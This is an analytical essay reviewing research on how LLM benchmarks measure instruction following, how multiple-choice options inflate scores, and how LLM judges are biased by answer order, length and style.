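Part of this loss may be a lack of skill, because printing a phrase backwards is itself difficult for models that process text in multi-letter tokens. Murthy and colleagues tried to sort the errors by cause. They counted a knowledge error when a model applied the instruction correctly to a wrong option, and an instruction error when it gave the right option unaltered. Their program could classify about 80% of errors. The strongest models made few knowledge errors but many instruction errors.

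They also included instructions that should have changed nothing, such as "add one if the answer is a number" when the answer was a word. Frontier models' performance fell by 10–15% with these instructions, which is harder to explain by a missing skill. All of these models date from 2024, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about the best current systems.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reasoning can get in the way of following instructions, even though it lets a model work out what a request requires before answering. The paper introduces MathIF, a benchmark of 420 maths problems, from primary school to competition level. Each has one to three constraints that a program can check, such as using no commas or responding in Chinese. Of 23 open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B followed the constraints best, but it met all of them on only 50.7%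 of problems. It solved 71.4% of the problems when they had no constraints and 64.3% when they did.

Fu and colleagues argue that models trade off solving problems against following constraints, partly because few of the responses they examined did both. I think that pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, solved 36.4% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints on 22.1%. If the two were unrelated, it would do both on about 8% of problems, only solve the problem on 28%, and only meet the constraints on 14%. Responses that did both would therefore be the smallest of these three groups even if there were no trade-off.

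Their interventions are more convincing. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on long worked solutions from a reasoning model, its average maths score rose from 13.6 to 23.1, but the share of problems on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. In another experiment, they repeated the constraints at the end of the model's reasoning, just before its final answer. Qwen3-32B then met all of them on 59.3% of problems instead of 43.8%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model evidently could follow many of the constraints it had been breaking, and the long reasoning between the request and the answer was probably part of why it broke them.

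Reasoning does not always harm instruction following. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran the same Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning on and off, which avoids comparing models with different training. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts passed by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. In Tencent's Hunyuan family, it helped three models and made no difference to the fourth.

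Although the average changes were small, 10–20% of prompts switched between pass and fail for the Qwen3 models. Reasoning raised scores by 5.3 points on constraints that involve counting or coordinating a whole response, but lowered them by 8.5 points on constraints that a single stray character can break. Much of the loss came from changes in answer length, and it shrank to about 2 points when Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length. He defined the two groups of constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models.

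When instructions conflict with a model's habits, reasoning seems to help. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, wrote 1,012 requests that go against common training practice, including some for deliberately wrong answers. One lists ten easy questions and tells the model to get only five right. On the English requests for wrong answers, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 58.4% and the version without reasoning 21.9%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.9%, while its GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, scored 30.8%. The failure that Farajidizaji and Raina found in very small models therefore also appeared in much larger ones. Reasoning does not always help, though. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 struggled to act as someone who is bad at maths, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 adapted better.

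Instructions can also make a model look less competent than it is. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved and wrote five constraints describing each successful answer, covering features such as length, keywords and method. They then gave the model the same problems with those constraints attached. Its earlier answers already met them, so it should have been able to succeed again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of these problems, averaged over maths, question answering and code. GPT-4.1 mini solved 76.3%, and only 50.8% in code, despite scoring 90.9% on IFEval.

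Some of this loss occurs even without added constraints. When Qi and colleagues only reworded maths problems at greater length, Qwen3-32B solved 95.5% of those it had solved before, compared with 91.3% when they added constraints. About half of its loss thus appeared without any new instruction. The rest still matters when interpreting instruction benchmarks, because a wrong answer to a heavily constrained prompt is weak evidence that the model cannot solve the problem.

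### Obeying without doing the task

The opposite error is to credit a model for compliance when its response is worthless, which can happen on IFEval because it does not score content. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, tested this with a "model" that returned the same string, such as "AAA", for every prompt. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, compared with 19.72 for GPT-2.

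The fixed string "AAA" earned its points mainly on formatting constraints, because it is in capitals, contains no commas and stays under any reasonable word limit. It got little or nothing from constraints that depend on content. Efrat and Levy had found that GPT-2 could hardly follow instructions, and its IFEval score is only about 2 points higher than that of a program that outputs "AAA" without reading the prompt.

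This baseline does not explain the high scores of recent models. Rescaling scores so that 17.55 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100 only lowers a score of 80 to about 76. The more serious problem is that a model could in principle get full marks with fluent text on the wrong subject, as long as it met every constraint. A high IFEval score therefore shows that a model can control the form of a response, but not that it can do the task well.

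MathIF partly solves this by also checking the final answer to each problem. "AAA" would still meet some of its constraints, but it would get no credit for the maths. The two scores can move in opposite directions, so a benchmark that checked only the constraints could record an improvement while accuracy fell. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraints for a small DeepSeek model, it met all of them on 21.7% of problems, up from 17.1%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 31.7% to 22.4%.

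## How answer options raise a score

A multiple-choice test can credit a model with an answer it could not have written on its own, because the prompt already contains the right answer. The second premise of the argument for instruction benchmarks depends largely on this possibility.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, state the difference formally. For a question $Q$, let $\mathcal{A}_Q$ be the set of all correct answers, in any wording. A free-form test gives the model $F$ only the question and checks whether its response belongs to that set:

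$$F(Q) \in \mathcal{A}_Q$$

A multiple-choice test adds one correct answer $a$ and some distractors $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and checks whether the model picks $a$:

$$F(Q, \{a, w_1, \dots, w_n\}) = a$$

A model given answer options only has to tell one correct answer apart from a few particular wrong ones, whereas without options it has to produce the answer itself.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the options are (A) 378, (B) 408, (C) 431 and (D) 4,080. To produce the answer, a model has to multiply. To select it, the model has other routes:

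- Guessing: a random pick is right one time in four.
- Elimination: the product must end in 8, because 7 × 4 = 28. That rules out 431 and 4,080, and a guess between the other two is right half the time.
- Cues in the options: 4,080 looks like 408 with a zero added, so the test writer probably made one from the other. An option that is the odd one out can be a similar giveaway. These cues work even if the model never sees the question.
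- Working backwards: 408 ÷ 24 = 17, so (B) is right.
- Correcting a slip: a model that gets 398 finds no such option, and either recalculates or takes the nearest one, which is 408.

The last route is visible in models' written work. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on 670 atmospheric science problems with and without four answer options. In the version without options, the model had to write a program that computed the answer. When the program's answer was far off, the same model often reached the same wrong value in its multiple-choice response and then chose the nearest option. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 61.9% without, even though the version without options accepted any answer within 20% of the correct value.

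Some problems had wrong answer keys. When Ran and colleagues removed those problems and allowed for guessing, the gap between multiple-choice and computed scores was still 12 to 27 points across six models. Removing the problems raised the computed scores by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, so the models must often have picked the keyed option even when it was wrong.

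### Reasoning before and after the options appear

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much of a multiple-choice score depends on seeing the options. They tested 27 models, from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks that included MMLU, ARC and several sets of maths problems. They presented the same questions in several ways:

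| What the model saw | How it answered |
|---|---|
| Question only | Reasoned, then wrote its own answer |
| Question and options together | Reasoned with both in view, then picked |
| Options only | Reasoned about the options, then picked |
| Question first, options afterwards | Reasoned about the question, then gave a letter at once |
| Question first, options afterwards | Reasoned about the question, then reasoned again before picking |

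The researchers first removed questions that make no sense without their options, such as those beginning "Which of the following". This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. For maths and coding questions that originally had no options, they mostly used an existing set of distractors drawn from the wrong answers of 60 open models. A program graded the free-form answers, so the main comparison covers only questions with answers it could check, such as numbers and formulas.

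Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when given the options before reasoning. o3 had less room to improve because it already scored 77.3% without options.

Some of any such gain is luck. If a model produces the right answer with probability $A_{FT}$ and otherwise guesses among $k$ options, its expected multiple-choice score is

$$A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k} = \frac{1}{k} + A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

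Raman and colleagues define exploitation, $E$, as whatever the actual multiple-choice score $A_{MC}$ adds to this:

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

Suppose a model scores 85% with four options and 60% without. If it guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer without options, it would score 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 0.70, so $E$ = 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. The options helped it answer 15 more questions in every hundred than guessing would explain.

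Nearly every model had a positive $E$, and reasoning models generally had the highest values. Picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

Some grading errors also inflate $E$, making exploitation look larger than it is. The program marks a free answer wrong if it is more precise than the stored one. If the stored answer is 3.14, a model that writes 3.1416 is marked wrong, though it would have picked 3.14 from a list.

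Later studies disagree with Raman and colleagues about which models gain most. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a gap between multiple-choice and free answers of about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. In *From Small to Large* (2026), withholding the options on medical questions cut accuracy by 31.3 points, and including them narrowed the apparent gap between small and large models. Guessing can explain part of this. With four options, it adds 17.5 points for a model that can produce 30% of the answers, but only 5 points for one that can produce 80%. $E$ removes the effect of guessing, and the three reasoning models in the 2025 study that exploited the options most by this measure still had fewer than 14 billion parameters, so size doesn't reliably predict how much a model gains.

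The timing of the reasoning mattered too. When a model had to reason about the question first and then give a letter at once, its multiple-choice score remained a good proxy for its free-text performance. To check that the options helped during reasoning, Raman and colleagues computed

$$E_{QMC} = (A_{MC} - A_{O}) - \left(A_{S} - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

where $A_O$ is accuracy with the options alone. $A_S$ counts a question as correct if the model either wrote the right answer or picked it after reasoning without the options. This gives the delayed format the benefit of the doubt, since some models wrote the right answer and then chose the wrong letter. Even so, all but one of the models in this comparison did better when they could see the options while reasoning.

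Most reasoning models cannot give a letter without reasoning again, so they can still reason about the options at the second stage. Qwen3 is an exception because users can switch its reasoning off. The Qwen3 models had a higher $E_{QMC}$ than any non-reasoning model.

### Missing answers and harder distractors

Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". In a four-option test, this removed the right answer from a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer from the rest.

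When the models saw only the options, this change cut the reasoning models' lead over non-reasoning models from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, against 30% for the others, and their written reasoning often treated the item as a trick question. When they saw the question before the altered options, most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower than on ordinary multiple choice. When the right answer was missing, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model correctly identified this in 58% of cases and picked a wrong option in the other 42%. It chose the new option in only 6% of the cases where another answer was right, so it had no general bias towards that option.

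Newer models vary widely on this test. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right option and told eleven models that they could answer "none". Depending on the model, they still picked a wrong option 12% to 97.5% of the time. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that six video models chose a wrong option with almost the same confidence as they had shown before the right one was removed.

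Harder distractors are a less reliable remedy. To compare MMLU-Pro with MMLU, Raman and colleagues rescaled options-only accuracy, $A_O$, on questions with $k$ options to $(kA_O - 1)/(k - 1)$, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A model that gets 32.5% with four options and one that gets 19% with ten both score 0.1. On this scale, most models exploited the options less on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but two Mistral models exploited them more. Reasoning models exploited MMLU-Pro more than non-reasoning models exploited MMLU. One possible reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's extra distractors. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on options alone and found that machine-written options tend to reveal more about the correct answer.

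### Hiding the options until the last step

If options help mainly by guiding the reasoning, hiding them until the end should remove most of the advantage. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested this on six video question-answering benchmarks. They tested Gemini 3.6 Flash directly, along with three agents that search a video step by step using tools. The table gives the results for one agent, Gaia, in per cent.

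| Benchmark | Chance | Options but no video | Free answer | Options at last step | Options from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 42.2 | 55.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 44.4 | 18.2 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 38.3 | 58.7 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 42.7 | 51.6 | 65.6 | 68.3 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.2 | 64.1 | 78.9 | 80.6 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 66.6 | 67.8 |

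Without the video, Gaia still scored above chance on every benchmark. Its margin over chance was, on average, about a quarter of its margin with the video, ranging from 11% on Perception Test to 40% on EgoSchema. Simple rules that compared the words in the question and the options, without using a model, beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points.

Some questions are easy to answer without the video. One EgoSchema question asks how someone works with "the clay and clay mould", and only one option mentions a clay mould. Another asks for two materials used to stir paint, and only one option names two. Other questions test general knowledge, such as the colour of the coat Melania Trump wore to a meeting in Helsinki. A score without the video therefore reflects clues in the options and the question, general knowledge and perhaps memory of the benchmark. The same applies to text benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash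 answered 67.4% of a sample of RACE reading questions correctly without the passage, according to *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. RACE has been public since 2017, so memory may have contributed.

Piercy and colleagues delayed the options by first having each agent answer a question without them and saving a record of every step. They then restored the agent to an earlier point, showed it the options and let it continue. In the strictest version, they restored it to the point where it had finished searching and could only choose an option.

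Across the six benchmarks, the three agents scored at most 3.4 points lower when they saw the options only at the last step than when they saw them from the start. On LVBench, Gaia scored 58.7% with free answers, 79.2% with options at the last step and 82.3% with options from the start, so adding options at the last step closed 87% of the gap. Across all six benchmarks and two LLM judges, it closed 79–100% of Gaia's gap. That share depends on how strictly the judges mark free answers, and falls as low as 33% if they accept half-correct ones. The 3.4-point figure does not depend on a judge, because both scores come from option letters.

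Delaying the options therefore kept them from influencing the search, but the agents still benefited from them when choosing an answer. Revealing the options halfway through raised the share of steps spent looking for a new clip from 4.0% to 10.1%, but the agent did not stop earlier or look at different parts of the video.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that answer options don't inflate scores if models reason before seeing them. But Raman and colleagues let models give only a single letter after seeing the options, whereas Gaia could compare the options with everything it had found. Raman and colleagues also warned that a reasoning model could exploit the options at the second stage, and Gaia's results fit that warning.

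A newer experiment with text suggests that models can keep most of their score even when they see the options only for a quick choice at the end. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had four small models write an answer before seeing the options and then match it to one of them. On MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini scored 81.6% this way and 81.8% when it saw the options from the start. Weaker models lost more in some cases, including 7 points for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge.

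Delayed options thus test whether a model has found enough to recognise the answer, which is easier than writing it. The options also still contain the wording cues, so the clay mould question is just as easy at the last step. But Gaia's free-answer scores probably underestimate its understanding. The judge compared each answer with the exact text of the right option, so an agent could lose credit for describing the same event differently. On EgoSchema, which asks for summaries, only 18.2% of Gaia's free answers passed, yet a separate model that had not seen the video could match 72.8% of them to the right option. Gaia's ability to produce answers presumably lies between those figures.

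### Is choices-only success always shallow?

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) dispute the common view among researchers that high choices-only accuracy proves a model is cheating or a dataset is faulty. (Balepur and Rudinger also wrote the earlier critique of multiple choice with Boyd-Graber.) They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Every model beat chance when shown only the choices, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where chance is about 25%.

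Reasoning improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and full-question accuracy in at least 25. More reasoning effort made the models write much more but raised choices-only accuracy only slightly.

The researchers then read 180 choices-only reasoning traces on ARC, half from correct answers and half from wrong ones, and classified the strategies in them. In some, the model used shallow cues, once picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled a relevant fact, noticed what the options had in common, or eliminated options that were false regardless of the question, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass. It also sometimes guessed the missing question. When such a guess led to the right answer, it matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when the answer was wrong.

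Those percentages do not prove that guessing the question caused the success, because a model that has already chosen the right option will tend to invent a question that fits it. Balepur and colleagues also cannot rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, although no guess matched an original question word for word. And a written trace may not reflect how the model really chose. In one of their three checks on this, GPT-5 identified the model's chosen option from the trace more than 90% of the time, which shows that the traces fit the answers but not that they produced them.

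The traces may be most useful for repairing individual questions. In one question, the options for an object that could demonstrate an exothermic reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

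Automatically screening out questions whose answer options give away the answer is harder, because models differ in what they can exploit. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) covers legal questions that had already passed an automatic screen. When shown only the answer options, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 still differed in accuracy by 18 points, while rewording the prompt changed a model's score by only 3 to 6 points.

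Balepur and colleagues make a good case that answering correctly from the options alone can take skill. Their argument is a weaker defense of multiple choice as a test of whether a model can produce an answer, because a model that reconstructs the missing question still picks its answer from a list.

### When the format lowers a score

Options can also make a model look worse. Hanna and Feng rotated the options of each MMLU question through every position and counted how often a model's choice changed.

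| Model | Accuracy with one order (%) | Accuracy by majority vote over all rotations (%) | Questions on which the choice changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 82.1 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 75.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 61.9 | 54.7 |

Llama's choice depended on the order for more than half the questions, yet voting across the rotations raised its accuracy by less than 3 points. Order seems to add a lot of noise to individual answers but lower the average only a little, because a new order that makes one answer wrong may make another right. Piercy and colleagues found that shuffling the options moved no video score by more than 1.3 points, but for the same reason, this is only weak evidence that the model kept choosing the same options.

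Reasoning before answering cured only part of Llama's problem. The researchers measured how much its accuracy varied with the position of the right answer, and the standard deviation fell from 5.6 points to 0.8. But its choice still changed on 53% of questions. It had largely stopped favouring particular positions without becoming any more consistent. (Some of the changes may be random variation in the hosted models and not an effect of order.)

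Failed answer extraction can distort the average far more. In one of Piercy and colleagues' runs on QBench-Video without the video, the benchmark's official scoring program gave Gemini 3.6 Flash 17.3%, while a more tolerant program gave the same answers 50.8%. The model had put its letter in brackets for 562 of the 868 questions, and the official program accepted only a bare letter. A score so far below the chance score of 37.3% is a useful warning sign, because a model that understands nothing should still do about as well as chance. On a run with the video, the same error could have been mistaken for poor understanding.

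Faulty answer keys lower scores too. In one LVBench question, options A and D both read "RACE TO RESCUE", but only D counted as correct. A full review of LVBench commissioned by Piercy and colleagues changed the correct answer on 313 of 1,530 questions. Gaia's score rose from 82.2% to 86.3% with the new key. A free-form test would have accepted "RACE TO RESCUE", but wrong answers in the key would still have lowered scores.

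### Changing how multiple choice is marked

Teachers have long known that counting right answers rewards guessing, and they have developed other scoring rules. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies six of them to 31 models. Negative marking gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1/(n − 1) for a wrong answer among n options. With four options, a random guess earns ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0 on average, the same as abstaining.

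Under confidence-based marking, the model gives a confidence level with each answer. A low-confidence answer scores 1 point if right and 0 if wrong, a medium-confidence answer scores 2 or −2, and a high-confidence answer scores 3 or −6. If the probability of being right is $p$, the expected scores are $p$, $4p - 2$ and $9p - 6$. Medium confidence therefore has the highest expected score when $p$ is between 2/3 and 4/5, and high confidence does when $p$ is above 4/5.

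Neither negative marking nor confidence-based marking changed the ranking of models much. On ARC, the rank correlation with ordinary accuracy was 0.94 for negative marking and 0.95 for confidence-based marking, close to the 0.93 from rewording the ordinary prompt. Two other rules changed the ranking more. Under elimination scoring (0.80), the model crosses out options as wrong and loses all credit if it crosses out the right one. Under "answer until correct" (0.86), the model answers again after each mistake and earns less credit with each attempt.

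"Answer until correct" was often the best predictor of which models people prefer on LLM Arena, a public site where users vote between replies. However, it takes much more compute, because the median input on SuperGPQA grew from about 1,600 tokens to 46,000.

Some of the changes in rank may reflect how well models follow instructions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.5% on ARC under ordinary marking, but 14.2% under elimination scoring and 0 when it had to give a probability for each option. The much smaller 8B model scored 68.4% and 74.8% under the latter two rules. The 70B model probably failed to give its answers in the required form, since it got most of the questions right under ordinary marking.

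*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* pools the options of several questions, so the model has to choose each answer from a longer list. When four RACE questions shared 16 options, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 96.3% to 92.9% and the smaller Gemma 4 26B fell from 91.8% to 76.8%. The gap between the two models grew from 4.5 points to 16.1, so most of the difference between them had not shown up in ordinary multiple choice.

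## How open-ended answers are graded and where graders err

Without answer options, a grader has to judge whether each reply is good. The third premise of the argument for instruction benchmarks is that graders can do this validly. Most open-ended requests have no single right answer to check against. A travel blog post about Hawaii, for example, could be good in many ways, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, note that it is hard to collect reference texts that cover them all. Benchmark designers therefore often ask the grader only which of two answers is better.

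### From two answers to a ranking

The Hawaii post comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In the second part, the model has to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. To compare two models, the evaluator puts the conversation and both answers into one prompt, and an LLM judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. The judge can also score a single answer out of 10. This takes fewer judgments when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

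AlpacaEval compares every model with the same opponent. The model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. For an instruction $x$, let $z_m$ be the model's answer, $z_b$ the baseline's, and $f(z_m, z_b, x)$ the probability that the judge prefers the model's. The win rate is the average over all instructions:

$$\text{winrate}(m, b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

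A model as good as the baseline, in the judge's view, scores 50%.

Chatbot Arena uses human voters. A visitor to the site types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. They chose paired comparisons because it is hard to get so many different people to apply one marking scheme.

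Models on the site face different opponents, so a plain win rate would favour a model that met weak ones. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and assumes that

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

A program then finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. If two models have strengths of 1.5 and 1.0, the first should win $1/(1 + e^{-0.5})$, or about 62%, of their contests. The leaderboard converts strengths to a scale like chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. One number per model is a simplification, since a model may be best at code and worst at poetry.

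Zheng and colleagues checked LLM judges against 58 human raters, most of them graduate students. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 85% of votes, while the raters agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models being compared were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better. A judge that agrees with people most of the time can therefore still rank the top models poorly, because the differences between them are small.

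### Order, length and self-preference

An LLM judge may prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, so that the two answers were similar, and showed them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude v1 did so in only 23.8% and picked whichever answer came first in 75%. An unbiased judge could also be inconsistent when answers are nearly identical, but it would favour each position equally often. GPT-4 favoured the first in 30% of cases and the second in 5%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the training data or from how these models process text left to right.

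The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. This doubles the number of judgments and turns many close comparisons into ties. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but a judge can still pick the same wrong answer in both orders.

Length is a bigger problem because developers can exploit it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding anything, and inserted the reworded copy above the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two. But GPT-4 Turbo favored longer answers when grading AlpacaEval. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they told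 it to give as much detail as possible.

Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the two models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general quality, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ measure how much length and difficulty matter for a given model. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. After fitting the equation, the researchers set $\Delta$ to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate how often the model would have won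 if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

A developer could try to cheat this correction by shortening a model's answers to requests it handles badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. The researchers therefore limit how much of the result the regression can attribute to length.

With the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% as its instructions changed. The correction helped less with Claude 2.1, whose win rate varied by 15.2 points before it and 12.1 points after. Some of the remaining variation may be fair, since a more detailed answer can be more useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the length instructions could still move one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29%.

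The correction also changed the rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase could be chance (p = 0.07), but if it is real, length affected the judge's ratings more than it affected the Arena voters' choices. AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length because human raters in their data showed a similar preference for long answers. The judge's preference became a serious problem once the benchmark was a public leaderboard and developers had a reason to make their models wordier.

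The evidence that judges prefer their own answers is weaker. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the bias exists. It is hard to test cleanly because rewriting an answer in another model's style usually changes its quality too. Evaluators can avoid the most obvious conflict by choosing a judge that is not one of the models being compared, though it may still favour models trained on its outputs.

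### Accepting wrong answers

An LLM judge may also accept a false answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. This happened even with simple problems that GPT-4 could solve on its own, because the answers it was grading misled it. When told to work out the solution before grading, it still made the error in 6 trials, often by repeating a mistake from one of the answers. The best method was to have GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then show it that solution as a reference, which reduced the errors to 3.

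The paper's opening illustration contains an error of this kind that its discussion doesn't mention. A user asks how it would affect daily life if the US Federal Reserve bought bonds. One model replies that interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up. This is backwards, since buying bonds pushes their prices up and interest rates down. GPT-4 nevertheless called the reply "relevant and accurate" and chose it as the winner. (The other reply was repetitive and had no real examples, so the choice of winner was probably right.)

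*JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is not, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o, prompted to write its own answer first, scored 56.57% overall and between 50.65% and 75% depending on the subject. This is much lower than the 85% agreement on MT-Bench, where the judge had to match people's preferences and many pairs were easy to tell apart. Newer judges are better at solving such problems, but the wrong answers they have to detect now also come from better models.

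Grading errors of this kind can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. A model with true accuracy $p$ then receives a score of

$$ps + (1 - p)f$$

If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65%. A weaker model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 57.5%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but their ranking is still correct.

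| | True accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 60% | 20% | 65% |
| Weaker model | 50% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Weaker model with a more fluent style | 50% | 50% | 72.5% |

If the weaker model writes so fluently that the judge accepts half of its wrong answers, its score rises to 72.5%. It overtakes the stronger model once the judge accepts more than 35% of its wrong answers. A larger test would not correct this, because the error is systematic. An evaluator who knew $s$ and $f$ could recover the true accuracy as (score − $f$)/($s$ − $f$), but $f$ differs between models, so people would have to mark a sample of each model's answers to estimate it.

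The danger is smaller when both models are usually right. With true accuracies of 95% and 90%, the same judge would give the stronger model 91.25% and the fluent weaker one 90.5%. The stronger model still ranks first because the judge has few wrong answers to accept, but the gap is so small that sampling error could hide it.

### Does style outweigh substance?

The example assumes that a fluent style makes a judge more lenient. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested how much style affects judges in Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic benchmark of 500 requests. The benchmark's judge writes its own answer, then compares the model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the two answers.

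Feuer and colleagues asked four judges for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria, then correlated each criterion with the overall score across models. The average correlations were 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. The judges ranked one fine-tuned model with only 8 billion parameters above GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues attribute this ranking to the model's long, instructive and blandly polite answers.

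The correlations alone do not prove that style determined the verdicts. The same judge produced all the ratings, and it might have rated a response's style highly because it had already chosen that response as the winner. Correctness also correlated highly with the verdicts.

A second experiment gives better evidence because the researchers deliberately altered the answers, making one kind of change at a time to every answer from the top-scoring model. To introduce factual errors, they edited each answer by hand to change one important fact, such as turning a claim that something always holds into one that it never does. GPT-4o mini made the stylistic changes, with instructions to leave the facts alone, and also judged the answers.

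| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

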